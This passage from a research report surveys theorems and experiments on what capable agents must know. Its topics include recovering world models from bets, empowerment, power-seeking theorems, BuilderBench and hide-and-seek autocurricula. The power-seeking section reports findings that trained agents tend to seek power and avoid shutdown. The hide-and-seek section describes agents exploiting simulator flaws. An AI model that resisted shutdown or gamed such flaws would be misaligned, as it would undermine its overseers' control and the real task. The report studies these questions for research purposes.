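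*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable performance and the agent's own. The theorem measures it as a proportion, δ. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard for every goal up to depth n, and that it never chooses at random. It makes no assumption about whether the agent plans. An outsider who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

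√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability from bets

The proof gives a procedure for doing this. Suppose that pulling a lever works with probability 0.7. The agent's goal is to pull it ten times and win one of two bets. The low bet is that the lever works at most r times, and the high bet is that it works more than r times. The agent's first action, before it touches the lever, commits it to one of the bets. Each pull adds two sub-goals (pull the lever, get a particular result), so ten pulls plus the first action give a depth of 21. The agent can always get back to the lever and has no time limit, so its chance of winning each bet depends only on the lever.

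| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes | Better bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | high |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | high |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | low |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | low |

An optimal agent switches to the low bet at r = 7. An outsider who sees only the agent's first action at each value of r can therefore estimate the probability as 7/10. This estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. More tries narrow the range. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state fills in the whole table.

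An agent with some regret gives a less precise answer. If δ = 0.5, it may take a bet that is only half as likely to win as the better one, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. For the lever, the theorem limits the error to 0.145 at depth 21 with no regret, and to 0.205 with δ = 0.5. With 1,000 tries (depth 2,001), the limits fall to 0.014 and 0.020, and even an agent with δ = 0.9 would reveal the probability to within 0.046. An agent that is moderately good at very long goals can therefore reveal more than one that is perfect at short ones. For rare events, the limit is larger relative to the probability. If an event has a 1% chance, the limit at depth 21 with no regret is 0.031, about three times the probability.

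The result does not hold for goals that the agent must reach at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's choices then put no useful limit on the probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and it would choose that action whether the chance of success was 0.9 or 0.6.

They also tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training data, the agent could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the depth. At every amount of training, the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked as long as average regret was low. This is encouraging for using it on imperfect agents, although the test environment was very small.

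### Random choices and hidden states

Many trained agents randomise their choices, and few observe everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below one half. At one half the method fails, because an agent can meet the standard by tossing a coin between the two bets. It takes the better bet half the time, but nothing can be inferred from its choices.

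Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough for agents that don't randomise. The agent bets on either a run of successes or a run of failures. With the lever, three successes in a row have a 0.34 chance and a single failure has a 0.30 chance, so an optimal agent bets on the successes. Four successes in a row have only a 0.24 chance, so it bets on the failure instead. Those two choices place the lever's chance of success between about 0.68 and 0.72. An agent's choices can therefore reveal its environment even if it is competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

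The theorem still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Because there is no time limit, an agent that wanders at random will eventually return to the lever as often as the goal requires. It only has to get the initial bet right. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent in a world where everything looked alike would not need to know anything about the hidden states. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The result therefore does not show that agents with poor senses must understand their surroundings.

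### Average performance and memory

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average across a family of bets, and also allows random choices. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent takes the worse side with probability w. Its regret on that bet is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

If the better side of a bet wins 80% of the time, always picking the worse side would give a regret of 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.03 on such bets picks wrong only 4% of the time. If the better side wins 51% of the time, always picking wrong gives a regret of just under 0.04. Low average regret therefore shows that an agent can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but gives almost no information about whether it can pick the better side when the odds are nearly even.

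Nayebi handles hidden states by having the agent bet on whether it will observe a certain result if it carries out a certain series of actions. Simple bets don't always reveal the agent's probabilities, since an event with a 60% chance and one with a 90% chance call for the same bet. An outsider can estimate these probabilities by offering the agent lotteries with known odds. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a 60% lottery but not to a 70% lottery, it considers the event between 60% and 70% likely.

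The same reasoning shows when an agent needs a memory. For example, a robot might pass either a red or a green light and later reach a door that looks the same in both cases. The door opens 90% of the time after a red light and 10% of the time after a green one. If the robot doesn't remember the colour, it will bet the same way in both cases and make the worse bet in one of them. Nayebi's theorem implies an average regret of at least 0.44 across the two cases. A robot with lower regret must remember the light, unless it has left a mark in its surroundings that makes the two cases look different.

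When the tests fall into separate groups, low average regret requires the memory to keep the distinctions that each group needs. Nayebi calls this *informational modularity*. A single undivided memory that held all the distinctions would satisfy the theorem, so the network need not have separate parts. The guarantee is weak for rare tests. Suppose average regret is 0.01 and the odds are like those in the door example. In a group that makes up half the tests, the memory can confuse such cases at most about 4.5% of the time. In a group that makes up 1% of the tests, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so an agent can perform well on average and still know nothing about what is rarely tested.

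### When the agent must find out where it is

In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the agent acts in one fixed environment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that knows its goal but could be in any of several environments, and has to work out which from experience. Suppose that good agents pass through the same state in two environments, and that no action is good there in both. Yamin and colleagues prove that a near-optimal agent's memory must then differ between the environments when it reaches that state. This holds if the agent's total discounted reward falls short of the best achievable by less than

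½ ρ γᵀ g

where ρ is the minimum probability of reaching the state, T is the latest step at which that happens, γ is the discount factor and g is the value lost by choosing wrongly. If reaching the state is certain, γ is 0.99 and g is 0.5, the threshold is about 0.20 for a choice at step 20 and 0.03 for one at step 200. When the choice comes late, an agent has to be much closer to optimal before its performance proves that it remembers anything.

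Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent's goal is to reach either the upper or the lower end, but in some episodes the up and down controls are swapped. An agent that ignores the swap and always picks one direction succeeds half the time. Agents without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because training in the two environments taught them contradictory lessons and they never settled on a choice at the fork. Agents that could see their last few steps succeeded 88% of the time, and recurrent networks, which carry information forward through the whole episode, succeeded 75–78% of the time. A memoryless agent that received a label for the controls succeeded every time. A recurrent network with the same label succeeded only 78% of the time, so the recurrent agents may have failed more because they were hard to train than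 because they lacked information.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell from the agents' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor shows whether they are swapped. Once an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right 50% of the time for agents without memory and at least 97% of the time for agents with memory, which suggests that the successful agents had learned to store the result of trying an arm.

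Yamin and colleagues also prove that an agent's memory can contain a local world model. If the memory is good enough to predict how well each action would serve a suitable set of test goals, a decoder can recover from it roughly what each action will do. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one type of recurrent network mispredicted the next state at the fork 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common result. However, much of the result is built into the theorem's assumption, because a memory that supports those predictions already holds most of what the decoder needs.

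### Lookup tables and new environments

All these theorems assume a competent agent and leave open whether training would produce one. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to succeed at a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment. Where nobody can learn such a model in advance, they expect that the agent will have to keep learning as it acts.

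The theorems also don't distinguish general procedures from memorised answers. They prove that an outsider could extract a world model from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues note that the agent need not use it for planning. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With ten tries, r can take 11 values for each transition, which makes 22,000 bets. A lookup table with the right answer to every bet would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but it would have no answer for a goal outside the table.

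The argument from limited capacity can fill this gap. Storing a yes-or-no answer to each bet takes 22,000 bits, while storing only the value of r at each switch takes about 7,000. With 1,000 tries per bet, the figures are about two million and 20,000. This rough count leaves out the capacity needed to turn a stored probability into a choice, but that capacity barely grows with the number of bets. So when an agent has many goals and little capacity, it does better to store the probabilities and work out its answers from them. Such an agent could also handle new goals.

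Even a world model that the agent can use covers only one environment. Suppose that pressing a button in a workshop always starts a pump and lights a lamp at the same moment. An agent that predicts this correctly can pursue any goal in the workshop without knowing whether the pump triggers the lamp or the lamp triggers the pump. But if someone removes the lamp, whether the pump still starts depends on which triggers which, and the agent can't work that out from its predictions. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one about agents that adapt to changed conditions, and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. General capability as defined in this report can involve both.

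### Agents with a single goal

Most of these results imply much less when a training environment rewards only one thing, as many do. A good regulator with one target may need only a fixed response, like the valve. When an agent trained only on the lever bet at r = 7 bets low, we can infer only that the probability is below about 0.74. Its memory needs to hold only the distinctions that affect this bet. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish situations that its goals never test.

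Hidden variation in the environment is an exception. Even if a ForkWorld agent only had to reach the upper end, it would still need to find out whether the controls were swapped and remember the answer. By the theorem of Yamin and colleagues, varying the conditions can make memory necessary even when the goal stays the same.

A single goal can also contain many smaller ones. An agent might get one reward for running a profitable business, but to earn it, the agent would have to make thousands of decisions that depend on what its actions will do. An agent good at this would probably have learned to predict a great deal. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't prove this, because their procedure relies on giving the agent different goals and comparing its choices. If the same routine always made money, the agent could learn that routine and little else.

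This also limits how much the theorem can explain about evolution. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple either-or navigation tasks could explain how a wide range of mental abilities arose, without a special role for scarce resources or complex social lives. Their reasoning applies to an animal that has to succeed at many long tasks, perhaps at the first attempt because failure would kill it. Most animals survive with a limited set of routines, and the ecological and social accounts of intelligence are attempts to explain why some lineages needed more. The theorem describes what an animal would have to know to succeed at many different tasks, but its environment has to create the need to do so.

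## When changing the surroundings demands more ability, and when less

An agent that makes lasting changes to its surroundings creates new situations for itself. Handling them could require broad ability, which an environment with one fixed goal often doesn't require. But an agent can also change its surroundings to make its task easier, and then it needs less ability than before. Both effects can occur with only one agent in the environment.

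### Three blocks on ten cells

If an agent is alone on a floor of ten cells, only its position can vary, so the environment has 10 states. Adding three identical blocks that the agent can move, each filling one cell, raises the number of states to 840, because there are 120 ways to place the blocks and each leaves seven cells where the agent could be. On a floor of 100 cells, three blocks raise the number of states from 100 to about 15.7 million.

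The number of possible tasks grows even faster. If a task is to get from one state to another, 10 states allow 90 tasks and 840 states allow 704,760, provided the agent can reach every arrangement. Because the blocks stay where the agent leaves them, one action can also serve many later purposes. A block next to a wall might later be useful as a step, a barrier or a marker. But adding objects doesn't always add possibilities. With nine blocks on the ten cells, there are only 10 states again, and the agent can't move.

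Tools that make further tools increase the number of possibilities in another way. In XLand 2.0, a large collection of simulated tasks, some pairs of objects combine into a new kind of object. If every pair of kinds produced a different new kind, three kinds would yield six more, counting pairs of the same kind. The resulting nine kinds would yield another 39.

These possibilities put pressure on the agent only if its reward depends on how the blocks are arranged. If it earns reward for standing in a far corner, the blocks are at most obstacles. If it earns reward for one arrangement and always starts from the same state, it can memorise a sequence of moves. A general procedure becomes worthwhile when the agent must produce many different arrangements, or when the best arrangement depends on conditions that vary.

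### Measuring an agent's options

*Empowerment* is a measure of how much an agent could affect its future. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's next n actions and the resulting state:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A ; S′)

The current state is s, A is the sequence of n actions, and S′ is the state that follows them. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. *Empowerment* (2013) describes this quantity as the capacity of a channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses. The quantity depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

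When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe an agent that can move in four directions on an endless grid. Its four actions lead to four different places, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. Its 16 possible two-step sequences end in only nine places, so its two-step empowerment is 3.17 bits. In a corridor with walls on two sides, the agent can only go left, go right or stay where it is, so its one-step empowerment is 1.58 bits. In a sealed cell, it can only stay where it is, so its empowerment is 0 bits.

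Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If an agent has two actions, and each produces the other's result 10% of the time, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. The standard n-step version of empowerment assumes that the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which the agent observes the state as it acts. This version is never lower than the standard one.

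### What agents build to gain options

Salge and colleagues put agents that maximise empowerment into a small three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by Minecraft. An agent could walk, pick up one block at a time, and place or destroy it. For each possible action, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions from the resulting state and counted the different locations where these sequences ended. It had no goal other than to choose the action with the highest count.

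Three agents used this rule and differed only in their bodies. The first could climb one block at a time, and it dug into the ground and built staircases with the blocks. The second could fly, so blocks were only in its way, and it destroyed many of them. The third could do neither and mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got out of a hole.

In another world, a stream of lava separated a climbing agent from most of the ground. The agent usually placed a block over the stream and crossed. Nobody had told it to explore or penalised it for dying, but a dead agent can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. The agent didn't need to plan the whole bridge, because picking up a block already increased its options, and so did placing it over the lava.

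The agents produced this intelligent-looking behaviour without learning anything, because the researchers gave them an exact simulator of their world and the counting rule. The experiment therefore shows that a simple drive can lead an agent with a good world model to reshape its surroundings a lot. A trained agent would have to learn that model, and training would favour learning it only as far as the reward required.

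### Why optimal policies keep options open

Many ordinary rewards also favour having options. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved this for agents that always act optimally in an environment with finitely many states, where the reward depends only on the state. Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left path leads to one place where it must stay forever, and the right path lets it choose between two such places. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and the best place is on the right in four of them. With 99 places on the right and one on the left, the best place would be on the right in 99% of assignments.

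The theorem applies to any reward function and covers every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the right path offers a copy of everything the left path offers, and perhaps more. Then at least as many reassignments make the right path strictly better as make the left strictly better. To prove this, Turner and colleagues take any assignment that favours the left and swap the rewards of the states there with those of their copies on the right. The new assignment favours the right, so each assignment that favours the left is paired with one that favours the right.

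The conditions depend on how much the agent values future rewards. If it discounts them, the copy has to match step by step, and few environments meet that condition. If it cares only about its average reward in the long run, only the states or cycles where it can end up have to match. Many more environments meet this condition, including the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions that could replace the game's usual scoring make it optimal to avoid being caught by a ghost right away, because being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes.

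Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state s as

((1 − γ)/γ) × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

where V*(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, γ is the discount factor and E is an average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state from which the agent can go to only one final place has a power of 1/2. With a choice of two places the power is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. More power isn't always better for most rewards. In one of their examples, a route that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour compared with a route that leads to 2/3.

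The theorem suggests that an agent that can reshape its surroundings will often find it worthwhile to build a bridge, and often won't find it worthwhile to destroy something irreplaceable. In Turner and colleagues' example of a robot in a room with a vase, optimal policies tend not to break the vase immediately. But the theorem assumes an optimal policy, so it presupposes the ability that training would have to produce. It gives a reason to think that lasting changes affect reward in many environments, but it doesn't show how much skill an agent needs to handle them.

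### From optimal policies to trained ones

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal and that agents in most real tasks can't observe everything that matters. They illustrate the first point with a fork. The left side leads to two outcomes, each reached by half of the actions available there. The right side leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. If each outcome has a random reward between 0 and 1, an optimal agent can expect 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can expect only 1/2 on the right and does better on the left, even though the left has fewer outcomes.

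Later work relaxes the assumption of optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training gives an agent some goal consistent with the rewards it received. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown when it faces that choice in a new situation. These results concern what trained agents would aim for and don't establish how broad their abilities would be.

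Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that we can learn little about how any particular agent will behave by counting reassigned rewards, since the agent pursues only its own. He also shows that the result depends on how we divide the world into states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. The theorem now implies that most reward assignments favour entering Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

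*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives more support to the idea that power is useful for most goals. It argues that results of this kind are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent moving three blocks has no such chance. Thorstad's objection also applies to the block example, because an agent has reason to distinguish among the 840 states only when the differences affect its reward.

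### Using the world as a memory

Reshaping its surroundings can also reduce what an agent has to do or know. To descend one level, the flying agent in the block world at first had to pick up a block, move down and destroy the block. Once it had cleared a shaft, it only had to move down.

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, studied how an agent's surroundings can replace part of its memory. They define an *artifact* as an observation that guarantees the agent made a specific, different observation earlier. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the fold, she can be certain she saw that page unfolded before.

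If an agent's history contains an artifact that guarantees an earlier observation, deleting that observation from the history loses no information about what the agent will observe next. The artifact already determines the deleted observation, so the full history contains no more information than the shortened one. Several artifacts that guarantee different observations allow several deletions. This theorem concerns the number of observations in the history and doesn't predict how much smaller the agent itself could be.

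To measure that, Martin and colleagues trained agents to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Each time an agent reached the goal, it earned one point and went back to the start. It chose its actions using only a small image of its immediate surroundings, with no memory of earlier images. The researchers compared simple linear agents of different sizes on an unmarked floor, a floor that showed the shortest path, and a floor where the agent's movements left a fading trail. The table gives the average number of points over 30 runs.

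| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path shown | Agent's own trail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

When the shortest path was visible, an agent with 16 weights per action did about as well as an agent with 400 on an unmarked floor. Each weight corresponded to one pixel of the image, so agents with fewer weights also saw less. The path may therefore have made up for limited vision as well as for a small memory.

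With 576 weights, the agents scored 9,553 on a floor with a misleading path, which led towards the goal and then turned away. That is slightly more than they scored with the shortest path, so they weren't simply following the lines. Random paths and geometric landmarks also helped at most sizes, presumably by making it easier for an agent to tell where it was.

The agents' own trails helped much less. Agents with 256 weights and a trail scored significantly more than agents with 400 weights and no trail, but this was the only size at which a trail clearly made up for having fewer weights. The comparison also overstates the trail's benefit, because without a trail the agents with 400 weights did worse than those with 256. Among agents with 256 weights, the trail raised the score by 11%, which is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. The researchers left neural networks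 out of this test because the ones they tried couldn't learn a good policy while the floor kept changing, which suggests that an agent's own changes can make learning harder as well as easier.

The trail also appeared automatically wherever an agent walked, so these agents didn't have to learn to make marks. The experiment gives good evidence that a marked environment reduces the capacity an agent needs, but weak evidence that agents reduce that need through their own actions.

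The argument from limited capacity is weaker when the environment stores some of what the agent needs, because the agent then has more room for separate skills and less need for a general procedure. It could use the spare capacity for other tasks, as people do when they write things down, but only if its reward depends on those tasks. An agent that relies on marks it leaves on the floor may also fail on a floor that doesn't hold them. Martin and colleagues suggest that current designs might already be capable of human-level performance in a suitable environment. If they are right, improving the environment could raise performance a great deal without giving the agent any ability it could use elsewhere.

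### What decides the direction

Whether changing the surroundings demands more ability depends partly on whether the changes create new problems. A beaver's dams create few new problems, and a finished staircase creates none. Construction can demand more ability when each stage changes what will stay standing.

*BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 construction tasks of this kind for a simulated robot arm that moves cubes. In one task, the robot has to build a T by placing two cubes side by side on top of a third. The obvious arrangement falls over, but turning the bottom cube by 45 degrees makes it stable, because the diagonal of a square is longer than its side. In another, the robot has to build a leaning tower of seven cubes by holding up part of the tower with a temporary scaffold, adding counterweights, then removing the scaffold and reusing it higher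 up.

A revised version of the paper reports tests of the language models GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with one run per task. When the models could make three attempts and keep notes between them, they solved over 90% of the easy tasks, which require only picking up cubes and placing them in order. Of the 27 hard tasks, Gemini 3 Flash solved two and the other models solved none. On the T task, Claude Opus 4.6 kept trying a placement that had already failed. In its third attempt it came close to the solution but concluded that placing two of the three cubes was the best possible result. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these scores don't measure what current models can do.

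The researchers also trained agents from scratch with seven algorithms on tasks with up to four cubes, and none had any success once the tasks became complex enough. BuilderBench shows that construction can require more than skill at moving blocks, but an environment that requires an ability won't necessarily produce it. Ghugare and colleagues observe that agents trained in complex games such as StarCraft and NetHack don't seem to acquire the common sense and reasoning that agents trained on human text do. They attribute this to the narrow range of skills that existing environments let agents practise. Another possible explanation is that small improvements in these games don't lead to general reasoning.

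The ability an agent needs also depends on whether changes accumulate. Suppose an agent makes one of three possible changes to its world each day. If the world resets every night, the agent only has to learn how to handle three outcomes. If the changes last and their order matters, there are 59,049 possible histories after ten days. BuilderBench tests accumulation within a task, since an early cube can support or obstruct later ones, but the agent doesn't build its next target on top of the last one. A direct test would train identical agents in two versions of a world, one that resets and one that doesn't, and then compare them on unfamiliar tasks. Accumulation could either help or hinder the development of general ability, because lasting changes can make later tasks easier, as a road does, or more complicated.

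Finally, reward may have a ceiling. If any hut that keeps out the rain earns full reward, training stops favouring better builders once the agent can reliably build such a hut. Likewise, under the simple update rule, a language model learns nothing from a task it solves on every attempt.

Even when a reward has no upper limit, repeating the same method can bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose an agent earns reward for how far a stack of blocks extends beyond the edge of a table. With one block on each level, it needs 4 blocks to reach one block length past the edge, 31 to reach two and 227 to reach three. Counterweights can make the stack extend further with the same number of blocks, so an agent that discovers them earns reward it would hardly get by practising the old method.

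A designer can keep a single agent's reward from levelling off by setting harder targets. Rivals can have the same effect without a designer. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for example, agents built forts and their opponents had to find ways in.

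## How competing agents create new tasks for one another

If an agent's rivals are also learning, it can face new problems even though the rules of the game stay the same. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, suggest that this could help with what they call the *problem problem*, which is that broadly capable agents need many varied training environments and researchers have to build them by hand. Building them is as laborious as designing video games.

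One example is a solitary player on a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best plan is to line the edge, where 72 stones enclose the other 289 points. A player who has discovered this has nothing left to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. Every good plan now gives the opponent a reason to look for a counter to it.

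An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of new challenges that adapting agents create for one another, without a designer. Leibo and colleagues think much of evolution worked this way. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later species evolved to depend on it.

### How a rival changes what is worth learning

Suppose the seekers in a game of hide-and-seek gain a point for each moment they can see a hider and lose a point for each moment they can't, over 144 moments. The hiders can run around in the open or shut themselves in a shelter. The seekers can start chasing at once or first spend 60 moments fetching a ramp. The seekers' scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

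| | Hiders run in the open | Hiders build a shelter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seekers chase at once | +56 | −144 |
| Seekers fetch a ramp first | −26 | +24 |

Fetching a ramp lowers the seekers' score by 82 points while the hiders stay in the open, but raises it by 168 once the hiders build shelters. The seekers also have to learn the necessary movements, such as dragging the ramp to the right wall and climbing it. Leibo and colleagues emphasise that choosing a strategy and learning to carry it out are different problems, and that a rival's change of strategy can create both.

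A rival can also help training escape a local optimum, such as the collection of narrow skills that blocked the general procedure in the earlier capacity example. If the rival makes existing skills worthless, agents lose no reward by giving them up. When chasing scores −144, a clumsy attempt with a ramp that scores −100 is an improvement. Leibo and colleagues call this *exploration by exploitation*, because agents discover new behaviour by pursuing reward while conditions change. However, the seekers must use a ramp successfully by chance at least once before they can learn from it.

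*Self-play* means training an agent against copies of itself. Researchers have used it for backgammon, chess and Go, and more recently for language models. It provides opponents of about the right strength, because a copy of the agent should beat it about half the time.

### Challenges within a group

Groups can create challenges for their own members too. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and an extra cow gives its owner 1 unit of milk but does 2 units of damage to the grazing, spread evenly among all ten. The owner gains a net 0.8 units, while the group as a whole loses 1. If every herder keeps adding cows, they ruin the pasture, and no herder can prevent this alone.

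A rule against extra cows would solve the problem, but someone has to watch for offenders, and each herder would rather leave that to the others. If they hire a watchman, someone has to check on the watchman. Leibo and colleagues argue that solving a social dilemma generally creates another one elsewhere, so a group could face a long series of problems of increasing scope. They leave open how to formalise and test this claim.

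### Cycling and forgetting

An autocurriculum can go in circles without making agents more capable overall. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to scissors, which loses to rock. Each new agent beats the one before it, but after three changes the agent is playing rock again. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats its latest opponent will also beat the earlier ones. This assumption often fails in games where players move simultaneously or can't see everything, such as poker and StarCraft.

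Many games combine cycles with differences in skill, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) analyses the two separately. In an invented example, each agent has a skill level and a style, which is rock, paper or scissors. Its score is the difference in skill, plus 1 if its style wins or minus 1 if its style loses. Against an identical copy, an agent can gain 0.1 by improving its skill by one step, or 1 by switching to the style that beats its current one. Training therefore favours switching, and after three switches the agent is back to its original style and no more skilled. But if it plays against past opponents with all three styles in equal numbers, switching gains nothing on average, so it can raise its average score only by improving its skill.

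Forgetting can also cause cycles. An agent that stops meeting an old strategy may forget how to beat it, and the strategy then works again. According to Leibo and colleagues, successful self-play programs usually prevent this by training against a large and varied collection of their past versions. Some forgetting is harmless. The Go program AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human sequences and later dropped some for new variations. Proofs show that self-play settles on an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden. In other games, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it can cycle and produce agents that are easy to exploit.

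Leibo and colleagues doubt that autocurricula alone would produce enough variety to solve the problem problem. Other animals also compete and cooperate, so competition and cooperation can't fully explain why humans became so different. They suggest that people avoided cycling through the same solutions because culture preserved earlier ones, which is roughly what a collection of past opponents does in self-play.

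### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tested whether competition could produce tool use in a simulated physical world. In each game, one to three hiders played against one to three seekers in an area with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

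At each step the hiders received a reward of +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Each game lasted 240 steps. The seekers could not move for the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and nobody received this reward during that period. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They received no reward for touching, moving or locking objects.

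The agents went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running and chasing | Seekers chase hiders, who run away | Early in training |
| Shelters | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers bring ramps to the shelters and jump in | About 100 million |
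| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building | About 110 million |
| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

These counts are approximate. In timed runs with the standard settings, reaching ramp defence took 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, over 34 hours.

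The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing was possible because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and if it held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too. Agents also exploited other flaws, and some hiders ran away from the play area, using boxes as shields. Competition rewards whatever works in the simulation, including tricks that would be useless elsewhere.

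In a variant called the food protection game, seekers earned reward by collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. Competition again led the hiders to build structures. The researchers expected a large fort around the food, but the hiders instead pushed the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, then trapped them there with boxes.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents, rewarding them for reaching situations they had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes often when the researchers judged novelty only by the boxes' locations, but much less when the researchers also counted rotation, speed and everything else the agents could observe. Competition gave agents a reason to use the boxes without anyone having to specify that boxes mattered.

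### What the progression depended on

The six stages appeared only under certain conditions. Training normally used batches of 64,000 short segments of play per update. Batches of 32,000 needed only slightly more games, but training with 16,000 or 8,000 never converged. Reachability might explain this, since successful uses of a tool are rare at first and a small batch may contain too few to stand out from chance. During training, a second network used information about the whole area to estimate how well the game was going. When it received only the agents' own observations, training with the same amount of computing did not get past ramp use.

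Less randomisation also led to fewer stages. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had only one agent and every game had the same seven boxes. Without walls, four stages appeared when team sizes varied from one to three agents, but only two appeared when each team always had one. In that case, hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields instead of building shelters. There were still two stages when the starting positions were also fixed.

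Baker and colleagues conclude that random variation helps agents discover tools, even though it widens the range of games. But removing the walls also removes doorways and corners, where agents can sometimes build a shelter with only one or two boxes. In a simpler environment with fixed interior walls and one or two doors in varying places, the agents still went through four stages. The walls may therefore have mattered as much as the variation, because they made it easier to start building.

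### Whether the abilities carried over

Baker and colleagues tested what the agents could do outside the game, using five tests with the same kinds of objects and actions but no opponents. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained on the exploration reward and with networks that had no earlier training. In four tests, the agents continued to learn on the new task. In the fifth, object counting, the researchers left the policy unchanged and trained only a small classifier to read the answer from the policy's memory.

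| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Sequential lock | Find out the right order for locking four boxes in separate rooms | Slightly better than both comparisons |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both comparisons |
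| Object counting | Remember how many of six boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than exploration training |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as no earlier training, but slower learning |

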